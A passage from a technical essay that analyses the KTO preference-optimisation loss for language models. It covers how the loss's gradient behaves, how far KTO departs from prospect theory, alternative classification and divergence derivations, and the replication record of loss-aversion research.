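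The analogy is loose. A reader remembers a recent answer with the question it addressed, whereas the estimate scores the answer as a reply to a different question. A batch can also mix feedback from many people, so it may not resemble what any one of them had just read. And even if readers' reference points are biased, they may not be biased in the same direction as the estimate.

The estimate of $z_0$ also depends on the batch size. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step, because smaller batches give a poor estimate even when the developer combines many of them into one update. A batch of one gives no estimate, since it contains no other answer to use. Because hardware limits how much text fits in a batch, it also affects $z_0$, which is meant to represent a reader's expectations.

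### Why no gradient flows through the reference point

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the loss's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The reference point $z_0$ depends on those parameters, so the full gradient would account for how $z_0$ changes with them. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead treat $z_0$ as a fixed number at each step, because this makes training much more stable.

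The value of an undesirable answer rises with $z_0$. If the gradient included the reference point, the policy could therefore reduce its loss on a bad answer by making mismatched text more likely, such as tax advice in reply to the pasta question. Desirable answers would make mismatched text less likely, and the balance between these effects would vary from batch to batch.

Leaving $z_0$ out of the gradient also affects an argument that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for why KTO works. They argue that if the policy makes a desirable answer more likely in some blunt way, the KL divergence also rises and the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to learn what makes that answer desirable. But with $z_0$ held fixed, the gradient contains no penalty for blunt changes, and the effect is indirect. When the implied reward and the reference point rise together, $z$ stays near zero, where the curve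 is steepest, so the example's gradient stays close to full strength. It weakens only once the answer's implied reward rises well above the reference point.

Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that the KL term "purely serves to control how saturated the loss is". *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. It gives the baseline the same role and uses a batch average to keep variance low. Jung and colleagues put the reference point midway between the average rewards of liked and disliked answers. Hugging Face offers a related loss that omits the KL estimate. None of these alternatives came from measuring what readers expect.

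### How fast an example loses its influence

With the reference point fixed, the gradient of the loss on one example is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y) = d(y)\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $d(y)$ is −1 for a desirable answer and +1 for an undesirable one. The last factor is the direction that makes the answer more probable. Everything before it only sets the sign and size of the change, so a desirable answer always pushes its own probability up and an undesirable one always pushes its own down.

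In the worked example, with $z = 3$, the size is $0.1 \times 0.574 \times 0.426 = 0.0244$ under either label. At $z = 40$ it is 0.0018, about 14 times smaller. Over the same range, the slope of the 1992 function falls by only about 27%, from 0.77 to 0.57. The table gives each slope as a percentage of its value at 3 nats, treating nats as if they were the 1992 function's units of money.

| Distance above the reference point | KTO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1992 function |
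|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 102% | 150% |
| 3 nats | 100% | 100% |
| 10 nats | 80% | 87% |
| 40 nats | 7% | 73% |
| 100 nats | 0.02% | 66% |

The 1992 function changes slope fastest near the reference point and then becomes nearly straight, while KTO's curve starts nearly straight and flattens far from the reference point. Changing $\beta$ doesn't remove this difference. With a $\beta$ of about 0.029, KTO's slope would match the 1992 function's 27% drop between 3 and 40 nats, but at 100 nats it would be 20% of its value at 3 nats, compared with 66% for the 1992 function.

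Distances of 40 nats are not unusual, because implied rewards add up over the tokens of an answer. Suppose the policy makes every token 22% more likely than the reference model does, which is 0.2 nats per token, and the reference point is zero. A 15-token answer is then 3 nats from the reference point, and a 200-token answer is 40 nats from it. Each token in the long answer gets about a fourteenth of the weight of each token in the short one, although the policy has changed both answers equally per token. A reader would have no reason to discount the long answer in this way.

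The flattening also happens on both sides. Suppose the policy has made a desirable answer far less likely, so that $z = -40$. This example most needs correcting, but it gets only 7% of the maximum weight. DPO's loss takes the logarithm of the sigmoid, so it would give a pair with a margin of −40 nats 98% of its maximum weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's gradient vanishes at both extremes, provided the last factor in the formula stays bounded. They think this protects against noisy labels but may also keep the model from learning from hard but correct examples.

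*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) describes how that could happen during ordinary training. Updates on early examples can make the model much less likely to produce answers that come later in the data. When training reaches those answers, their implied rewards are far below the reference point and their gradients are too small to reverse the drop. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for KTO's weak results in its experiments.

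### Departures from the 1992 function

KTO differs from prospect theory in the following ways.

| | Prospect theory, 1992 | KTO | Reason that Ethayarajh and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of values | Unbounded | Between 0 and $\lambda_y$ | The power function is unstable, and the sigmoid is also concave in gains and convex in losses |
| Shape at the reference point | A kink, with losses 2.25 times as steep as gains | Smooth | None; it follows from using the sigmoid |
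| What the loss-aversion weight depends on | Whether the outcome is below the reference point | Whether the label is undesirable | A desirable answer stands for a gain and an undesirable one for a loss |
| Loss aversion | Median of 2.25 | None by default, since both weights are 1 | The best weights depend on the data and the task |
| Unit | Money | Nats | Text has no monetary payoff, and language models already train by reducing surprisal |
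| Reference point | Usually what the person already has | Average implied reward, which moves during training | People judge an answer against all possible answers |
| Probabilities | Distorted by a weighting function | Not weighted | People don't see the full range of a model's answers |

The changes to loss aversion matter most for whether KTO describes people. Prospect theory defines a loss as an outcome below the reference point, but in KTO the weight depends on the answer's label. A desirable answer can also fall below the reference point, if it is less likely under the policy than the baseline calls for. If a developer sets $\lambda_U$ to 2.25 and leaves $\lambda_D$ at 1, a desirable answer 3 nats below the reference point still has a weight of 1, even though the policy has moved it in the wrong direction. An undesirable answer at the same position has a weight of 2.25, although the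 policy has already pushed it down as it should. This setting makes the policy more sensitive to bad answers as a class, which may be useful, but it doesn't put a kink in the value curve.

With the default weights, even that asymmetry disappears. A desirable answer 3 nats above the reference point is worth 0.074 more than a neutral one, and one 3 nats below is worth 0.074 less. Under the 1992 function, the values are 2.63 and −5.92.

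KTO's default weights for thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples are both 1.0, so the two labels get the same weight at the same distance from the reference point. Descriptions of KTO often miss this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes KTO as relying on the insight that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, yet gives the equal defaults a few lines later. Hugging Face's manual likewise describes the method as weighting examples "asymmetrically to reflect human loss aversion", but lists equal defaults and explains the weights as a correction for having more examples of one label than the other.

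That correction is what developers mostly need the weights for. The manual advises setting them so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{4}{3}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, a developer would keep $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ somewhere between 10 and 13.3. Nobody would conclude that the users care ten times as much about good answers as about bad ones. When the two labels are equally common, a loss aversion of 2.25 would put the ratio at 0.44, far outside the recommended range.

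The range came from experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who acknowledged the conflict in the paper's first version. They wrote that the range suggests a value function "more gain-sensitive than loss-sensitive", unlike the original. They added that a developer might raise $\lambda_U$ for a task where avoiding bad outcomes is very important. This is a sensible way to tune a loss, but it treats loss aversion as a choice about the application rather than a fact about readers.

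KTO's default settings keep the diminishing sensitivity of Tversky and Kahneman's curve but not its loss aversion. The diminishing sensitivity is much weaker than in their curve near the reference point and much stronger far from it.

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of a model's answers. That reason seems to conflict with the choice of reference point, since the exact reference point is an average over that range, which people couldn't know. The mismatched estimate uses only a few recent answers, so in one sense it avoids the conflict. But then the psychological claim depends on the estimate rather than on the KL divergence it is supposed to approximate, and a more accurate estimate of $z_0$ would make KTO a *less* realistic model of a reader.

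## Explanations of KTO that do not use prospect theory

KTO's loss is based on a theory of how people feel about gains and losses, but its mathematical properties can be analysed without that theory. If those properties alone would lead us to expect good models, then good models are weak evidence that KTO describes how readers judge text.

### What the KTO paper proves

Ethayarajh and colleagues asked why KTO could match or beat DPO when both used the same preference data. Splitting each pair into two examples makes better use of the data, but this can't be the full explanation, because KTO still beat DPO when they kept only one answer per prompt. They offer a proposition and two theorems as explanations.

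KTO's gradient approaches zero as the implied reward becomes extreme (Proposition 4.1). This limits the harm from mislabelled answers, but it can also stop the model from learning from answers that are hard and correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to retain more of the hard answers. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the weight of an example 40 nats below the reference point from 7% of the maximum to 42%.

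The proof relies on the flat ends of the sigmoid, which Tversky and Kahneman's function lacks. Any protection KTO gets from ignoring extreme examples therefore comes from its departure from prospect theory.

Theorem 4.2 states formally why preference pairs can't reveal felt values. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy or the Bradley-Terry preferences, but it does change the felt values if the reference point stays fixed.

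Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was wider with human judges than with GPT-4. People preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, while GPT-4's rates were 65.2% and 60.0%. But GPT-4 agreed with only about two thirds of the individual human verdicts, and a noisier judge would pull both rates towards 50%, which would narrow the gap by itself.

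The theorem also depends heavily on its condition that KTO's reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. If it moved with them, as an average over answers to the same prompt would, the values would stay the same. And KTO works with implied rewards, not true ones. Adding a constant to every true reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy's implied rewards, because $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant. So the theorem shows that preferences don't determine felt values, but it doesn't show that KTO recovers them.

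### Contradictory and mistaken labels

Theorem 4.3 deals with annotators who disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. Writing $u = \beta(h_a - h_b)$ for the scaled difference in implied rewards, DPO's loss on the prompt is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(u) = p$. Solving for the policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}$$

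With 60% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. DPO's best policy gives the minority's answer the higher probability only if the reference model already makes it more than 58 times as likely as the majority's. That ratio is only about 4 nats, and two 200-token answers differ by that much if their average surprisal differs by 0.02 nats per token. The multiplier also shrinks quickly, to 2.25 if $\beta$ rises to 0.5 with the same agreement, or to about 1.5 if the majority narrows to 51% at $\beta = 0.1$.

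KTO receives the same disagreement as labels on single answers. Answer $a$ is labelled desirable in 60% of its examples and undesirable in 40%, and the reverse is true of $b$. With equal weights, the upward and downward pushes on $a$ partly cancel, leaving $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ of the upward push that unanimous labels would give. The downward push on $b$ shrinks by the same factor. Each update is therefore smaller but still raises the majority's answer relative to the minority's.

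Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO does better in the worst case, and that DPO should do better when the data contain little noise and few contradictions. However, their comparison is uneven because it compares DPO's final optimum with the direction of a KTO update. DPO's first update from the reference model also favours the majority. DPO stops once it has multiplied the odds by 58, as the KL penalty in the RLHF objective requires, but KTO has no such stopping point. If training continued for long enough in this two-answer case, KTO would give the majority's answer every time, even for a majority of 51%. This is useful if the minority made mistakes, but less useful if they had different tastes.

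The theorem also assumes no loss aversion, and putting Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion into KTO would remove the guarantee. If $\lambda_U$ is 2.25 and $\lambda_D$ is 1, the upward push on answer $a$ is still 0.6, but the downward push is $0.4 \times 2.25 = 0.9$. Training then pushes the majority's answer down with a net force of 0.3 and pushes $b$ down with a net force of 0.95. Since these are the only two answers, one of them must gain probability, and on the first update it is the minority's answer whenever the reference model favours that answer by more than 3.2 to 1.

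The same arithmetic covers labels that are simply wrong. Let $t$ be the scaled distance from the reference point, $\beta z$. KTO's loss is $\ell(t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$ on a desirable answer and $\ell(-t)$ on an undesirable one, and for every $t$ the two add up to 1. In the study of classification with noisy labels, a loss with a constant sum is known as symmetric. If annotators flip a fraction $e$ of the labels at random, the expected loss is

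$$(1-e)\,\ell(t) + e\,\ell(-t) = (1-2e)\,\ell(t) + e$$

The loss on noisy labels has its minimum in the same place as the loss on clean labels. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces the gradient to 60% of its size but doesn't change its direction.

The ordinary logistic loss, $-\log\sigma(t)$, lacks this property. Its values at $t$ and $-t$ add up to 1.39 when $t = 0$ and to 10 when $t = 10$, so flipped labels move the minimum. A good answer's reward should be as high as possible, but with 20% of labels flipped the loss is lowest at $t = 1.39$. Like DPO's loss, it gives almost full weight to examples whose rewards strongly contradict their labels, so a wrong label on such an example does more damage than under KTO.

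Unequal weights break the symmetry because the two halves then add up to an amount that depends on $t$. With a loss aversion of 2.25, training makes an answer more likely only if more than 69% of its labels are thumbs-up. A statistician could describe this as a classifier that weights one kind of error more heavily than the other, without referring to how people feel.

### Deriving a loss from classification

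Jung and colleagues explain without prospect theory why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are enough to train a model. They treat the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an answer got a thumbs-up. Its score for an answer is the scaled implied reward, $r = \beta h$, and the predicted probability of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(r)$. The standard loss for a classifier like this is binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log\sigma(r)$ on a liked answer and $-\log\sigma(-r)$ on a disliked one.

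Their main theorem links this to DPO. For any two numbers $s$ and $t$,

$$(1+e^{-s})(1+e^{-t}) = 1 + e^{-(s+t)} + e^{-s} + e^{-t}$$

The last two terms are positive, so the left side is larger than $1 + e^{-(s+t)}$. Take logarithms, and let $s$ be the winner's reward $r_w$ and $t$ the loser's reward with its sign reversed, $-r_l$. The result is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l) \;>\; -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

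The right side is DPO's loss on a pair of answers. The left side is the classifier's loss on the same two answers, which splits into one term for each answer. A developer can therefore reduce an upper bound on DPO's loss without having two answers to the same prompt.

The bound can be loose. If the winner's scaled reward is 3 and the loser's is 1, DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 1.36, mostly because the classifier wrongly predicts a thumbs-up for the loser. Jung and colleagues reduce the gap by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from every reward. This doesn't affect DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The sum of the excess terms, $e^{-(r_w-\delta)} + e^{r_l-\delta}$, is smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the two rewards. With $\delta = 2$, the classifier's loss drops to 0.63. For unpaired data, Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to the midpoint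 between the two groups' average rewards, smoothed over recent batches.

Jung and colleagues added the shift to tighten an inequality. It is in the same place in the formula as KTO's reference point, which Ethayarajh and colleagues included because people judge outcomes against expectations.

Their complete method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), also corrects for differences between prompts. If a deployed model writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code, and a classifier could learn to distinguish the topics rather than good answers from bad ones. BCO therefore multiplies the loss on each disliked answer by an estimate of how much more common its prompt is among the liked examples. A small separate classifier makes this estimate from the prompt's text. If it gives a prompt a 75% chance of coming from the thumbs-up data, the weight is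 $0.75/0.25 = 3$.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on the open models StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a preference dataset from Anthropic, KTO raised the win rate by about half as much as DPO. The plain classifier loss also fell short of DPO, but adding the reward shift improved it greatly. The shifted loss beat DPO in two of the combinations of model and dataset.

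They then built three datasets of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers scored for helpfulness. Each dataset held the answers of one model, and an answer counted as a thumbs-up if it scored 5 and a thumbs-down if it scored lower. BCO improved on the version without prompt correction in every case, whereas KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three datasets. Against answers from GPT-3.5, StableLM's win rate was 12.2% with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt correction and 16.2% with both.

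KTO may have been at a disadvantage in these tests. Jung and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. They report that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. Still, the results show that a loss derived from classification can align a model using binary feedback, which is what KTO was designed to do.

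The bound doesn't extend to KTO. Since $1-\sigma(t)$ is never larger than $-\log\sigma(t)$, KTO's loss lies below the classifier's loss. DPO's loss does too, so this doesn't establish how KTO's and DPO's losses compare. When a policy ranks a pair badly wrong, KTO's loss on the two answers stays below 2, while DPO's grows without limit. The theorem explains why learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can work, but it doesn't explain the particular shape of KTO's loss.

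### KTO as an estimate of a distance

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an account that does cover the curve. It treats good answers as samples from one distribution, $D^+$, and bad answers as samples from another, $D^-$. In this account, training a model on feedback amounts to estimating a divergence between $D^+$ and $D^-$, which measures how far apart they are. The choice of loss determines which divergence is estimated. The paper matches KTO with the total variation distance and BCO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

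For KTO, the argument is short. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any set of answers. We can also find it by searching over all functions $g$ that give each answer a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{TV}(D^+, D^-) = \max_{0\le g\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[g]\big)$$

The best $g$ is 1 on answers that are more common among the good ones and 0 on the rest. With both weights at 1 and equal numbers of good and bad answers, the average KTO losses on the two groups add up to

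$$1 - \big(\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\sigma(\beta z)] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[\sigma(\beta z)]\big)$$

The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as $g$. Reducing KTO's loss increases the difference in the brackets, and the loss cannot fall below one minus the total variation distance.

Suppose only two answers exist. Answer $A$ makes up 80% of the good examples and 30% of the bad, and answer $B$ makes up the remaining 20% and 70%. The distance is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. To reach it, the policy would need an infinitely high reward for $A$ and an infinitely low one for $B$, and it would need the same rewards if $A$'s shares were 51% and 49%. Theorem 4.3 shows the same all-or-nothing behaviour. BCO's ideal rewards are graded, because each is the logarithm of the answer's share of the good examples divided by its share of the bad, which is 0.98 for $A$ and −1.25 for $B$.

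Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) state in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that such results assume some policy can produce exactly the ideal function's rewards. No policy can do this for total variation. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so if the reference model gives $A$ a probability of 50%, its implied reward can never exceed 0.69 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference point of zero, the sigmoid then reaches only 0.52. Whole answers start out far less probable, so their rewards have much more room to rise, but the answers must share the available probability. The total variation distance is therefore a limit that training with KTO's loss moves towards but ends well short of.

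Once a loss corresponds to a divergence, choosing another divergence gives a new loss. Haldar and colleagues propose KLDO, which uses the KL divergence. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form in which KLDO's penalty for an answer with reward $r$ is $-r$ if the answer is good and $e^{r-1}$ if it is bad. The penalty on a good answer falls by the same amount for each unit of reward, so there is no diminishing sensitivity to gains. The penalty on a bad answer rises faster as its reward increases.

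They compared a range of such losses on safety training, where the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal, using two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The total score, where higher is better, is the average of general ability and robustness, which includes resistance to attacks.

| Loss | Penalty on a good answer | Penalty on a bad answer | Score, 7 billion parameters | Score, 1.5 billion parameters |
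|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Trains on pairs | Trains on pairs | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| KTO | $1-\sigma(r-\beta z_0)$ | $\sigma(r-\beta z_0)$ | 47.4 | 35.0 |
| KL | $-r$ | $e^{r-1}$ | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| BCO | $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$ | $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$ | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| Total variation | $-\tfrac12\sigma(r)$ | $\tfrac12\sigma(r)$ | 58.5 | 45.1 |
| Reverse KL | $e^{-r}$ | $r$ | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $-r$ | $r+\tfrac14 r^2$ | 66.1 | 46.9 |

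The KL loss and the $\chi^2$ loss both beat KTO at both sizes. The $\chi^2$ loss's penalty on a bad answer falls until the reward reaches −2 and then rises again, which resembles no value function in psychology. But refusing harmful requests is an unusual task with a fairly clear right answer, and a loss that suits it may not suit judging prose.

The divergence account doesn't explain these results well either, because knowing which distance a loss estimates doesn't tell us how well it will train a model. KTO and the total variation loss estimate the same distance and differ mainly in KTO's reference point, yet their scores are 11 points apart on the larger model. The best divergence also varies between experiments. When Haldar and colleagues trained a small model to rank five answers, the correlation between the model's ranking and the target was 0.15 with total variation and 0.09 with KL.

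### Several derivations for one loss

DPO also has alternative derivations. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, treat training as matching a likelihood ratio and obtain a family of losses that includes DPO as a special case. *Differential Information* (2025) starts from an equivalence between preference optimisation and matching a target distribution. Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, re-derive DPO as an estimation problem with Gaussian noise.

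In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki use no model of human choice. They argue that if a method assumes Bradley-Terry and people don't choose that way, more data won't necessarily bring the trained model closer to what people prefer. Their method directly estimates how much more common each output is among preferred outputs than among unpreferred ones.

Given these alternative explanations, we can't infer from KTO's success that readers have a reference point and diminishing sensitivity. The success would be evidence of these biases only if it were more likely when readers had them than when they didn't, and a bounded, symmetric loss should cope well with noisy labels in either case. The alternatives don't refute the derivation from prospect theory, since a formula can follow from several sets of assumptions. Readers might well have these biases even if KTO would train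 good models without them.

KTO's results fit this reading. One of its largest gains over DPO, 13.5 points on a set of mathematics problems, came after training on UltraFeedback, where the labels are synthetic rather than supplied by human readers. Whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct also doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves attribute KTO's advantage on this dataset to noise and contradictions in the synthetic labels.

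A defender of the psychological account can reply that the statistical account can be true as well. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, describes how people choose and is also an ordinary statistical classifier. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) analyzes the simplest case of KTO, a model with only two possible outputs, and finds that it closely resembles logistic regression with a reference point and separate weights for the two labels added. It calls KTO "a prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression". In the two-output case, the reference point multiplies the classifier's log-odds by the probability of the other output, which cuts the margin of a classifier that is 90% sure from 2.20 to 0.22. Prospect theory could be the reason for including such a term even if statistics explains its effect.

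The reply is sound, but it shows only that the psychological account is possible. Training results can support that account only if it predicts something that the statistical accounts don't, and the clearest test is how the two labels are weighted. Loss aversion implies more weight on bad answers, while the total variation argument requires $\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$, so that each group counts equally however many examples it has. The range that Hugging Face recommends starts at that balance and extends towards *more* weight on good answers. The statistical account fits this recommendation better, although the weights that score best on benchmarks could still differ from the weights readers give to good and bad answers.

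## Behavioural experiments on gains and losses

The design of KTO started from a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, based on 25 graduate students' answers to questions about money. Experimenters have since looked for the same asymmetry in many other people and settings, a few of which are more like reading than betting is.

### Where the curve came from

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) sketches a curve to explain the majority answers to short hypothetical choices, without fitting it to the data. The respondents were students and university faculty in Israel, Sweden and the United States, with between 64 and 141 people answering each problem. In one problem, 80% preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, roughly a family's monthly income, to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts became losses, 92% preferred the gamble. The gamble's expected value was a gain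 of 3,200 in the first case and a loss of 3,200 in the second, so most people accepted a worse average outcome both times, first to avoid a risk and then to take one. A curve that is concave for gains and convex for losses produces both answers.

Another pair of problems isolates the effect of the reference point. One group imagined having received 1,000 pounds and chose between a sure 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more; 84% took the sure amount. A second group imagined having received 2,000 pounds and chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000; 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same final sums, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so they would have chosen alike if people cared only about the final sum.

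None of these problems includes both a possible gain and a possible loss, so they cannot measure loss aversion. The coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies every loss, so it cancels from the comparison when all the outcomes are losses. As evidence of loss aversion, Kahneman and Tversky relied in 1979 on the observation that most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same amount.

The KTO paper blurs the difference between loss aversion and caution over gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate loss aversion with a gamble that returns $100 with 80% probability and $60 otherwise, which a person might give up for a sure $60. But that gamble never pays less than $60, so prospect theory predicts that people will keep it. The paper gives the expected value as $80, which would be right if the worse outcome were $0. Even then, the gamble would contain no losses, so the example would show caution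 over gains rather than loss aversion.

Tversky and Kahneman measured loss aversion in the 1992 experiment. Students from Berkeley and Stanford attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25, so their choices did not affect their pay. (Tversky and Kahneman write that, in their experience, paying people according to their choices had made little difference.) A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance to win $150 and a 75% chance to win $50, beside seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each amount, then did the same with a second list of more closely spaced amounts. The student's cash equivalent for the gamble was the midpoint between the lowest sure amount they accepted and the highest they refused.

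The students priced 56 gambles in this way, half over gains and half over losses. The evidence on loss aversion comes from just eight further problems. In four of them, the computer varied the prize in a 50-50 bet to find the smallest prize for which the student would take the bet.

| Possible loss | Median prize required | Prize divided by loss |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $61 | 2.44 |
| $50 | $101 | 2.02 |
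| $100 | $202 | 2.02 |
| $150 | $280 | 1.87 |

Two of the other problems differ only in that one adds $70 to every amount. In the first, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger prize. To accept a loss $30 larger, they wanted a prize $62 larger. With $70 added, every outcome was a gain, and they wanted only $29 more to accept the same $30 difference. This is good evidence for a kink at zero, because a smoothly curving function would not change so much over such a small shift. The near match between $29 and $30 also shows that the curve for gains is nearly straight.

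Tversky and Kahneman then estimated the parameters separately for each student and reported the medians. They cautioned that fitting a formula tests both the formula and the theory, and they put more weight on the qualitative patterns. The medians don't quite reproduce the students' own answers. With the median probability weights (0.42 for an even chance of a gain and 0.45 for an even chance of a loss) and a $\lambda$ of 2.25, a student would need a prize of about $274 to accept a possible loss of $100, but the median student asked for $202. With the same weights and exponent, the prizes in the table imply a $\lambda$ between about 1.6 and 2.0. Individual answers were also noisy. When students priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged 0.55.

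### How the results have held up

The results from the 1979 problems have mostly replicated. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. With the countries pooled, 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 comparisons between items replicated. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

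The framing effect, in which people choose differently when equivalent outcomes are described as gains or as losses, replicated in every country. The reflection effect, in which people avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses, was the weakest result, replicating in 73% of the tests across items and countries. So the evidence is stronger for a reference point than for risk-seeking below it, and KTO's sigmoid incorporates both. Ruggeri and colleagues also say that their replication can't resolve the criticisms of loss aversion, because the original items didn't test it directly.

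The largest body of evidence on loss aversion comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The mean coefficient was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. On this evidence, the estimate of 2.25 is somewhat high, but people who choose between gambles still weight losses about twice as heavily as gains on average.

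That narrow interval describes the mean, and individual results vary much more. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the 2021 working paper by Brown, Imai and colleagues, reports estimates from 0.04 to 23.46, with a median of 1.69 after removing duplicate summaries of the same data. Its model estimates a standard deviation of 0.74 between papers after allowing for sampling error. If the model's fitted distribution is correct, a new paper's underlying coefficient has a 95% chance of falling between 0.9 and 3.8. A developer who borrowed $\lambda$ for a new kind of outcome would face that wider range of plausible values, even if the outcome were another sort of money gamble.

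Other ways of pooling the evidence give lower figures. One earlier meta-analysis refitted a single version of prospect theory to the raw data of 17 articles and got 1.31. Another, on how consumers choose between brands, got 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model.

People also differ in how they weigh gains and losses. Recent laboratory studies of work and exchange classify about a quarter of their participants as gain-seeking, meaning that they respond more to gains than to losses. A model trained on everyone's feedback with a single value of $\lambda$ would misrepresent these people even if that value were right on average.

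A more damaging kind of variation comes from the design of the experiment. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject a set of 50–50 bets, and varied the range of gains and losses in the set. When gains ran up to $40 and losses only up to $20, people looked loss-averse. When the ranges were equal, loss aversion largely disappeared, and when losses had the larger range, it reversed. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, summarises the result as a change in the estimated loss-aversion coefficient from below one to well above two.

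Walasek and Stewart's explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have met recently. If gains go up to $40 but losses only go up to $20, a $20 gain ranks in the middle of the gains, while a $20 loss is the largest loss. A bet to win or lose $20 then looks bad, although the person's attitude to losses hasn't changed. Many studies of loss aversion use larger gains than losses because most people would otherwise reject nearly every bet, and this choice may inflate their estimates.

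If readers judge text in the same way, their apparent loss aversion would depend on the batch of answers they saw. Suppose the good answers in a batch range from acceptable to superb, but the bad ones are all only slightly flawed. A slight flaw would then rank among the worst flaws, while an equally slight merit would rank low among the merits. Annotators would therefore look more loss-averse than they would with a batch full of disastrous answers, and a $\lambda$ estimated from one batch would be wrong for the other.

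In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence doesn't support a general rule that losses have more impact than gains, and that many famous demonstrations of loss aversion have other explanations. For instance, someone who declines to trade a mug for a pen may see no reason to do anything, and this inertia could explain the refusal even if losing the mug caused no extra pain.

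Several replies defended a weaker form of the claim. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz argued that loss aversion is real but depends on the situation. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) found loss aversion in all five samples they studied, a total of 17,720 people, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject. Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif then reopened the dispute with a reanalysis, *Loss Aversion Is Not Robust* (2025). Like the experiments of Walasek and Stewart, it links the size of the loss-aversion coefficient to the range of gains and losses on offer.

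Both sides now accept that the coefficient varies with circumstances, but they disagree about whether a substantial asymmetry remains once researchers have accounted for those circumstances. For text, the agreement matters more than the dispute, because a loss function with a fixed $\lambda$ assumes the coefficient is constant.

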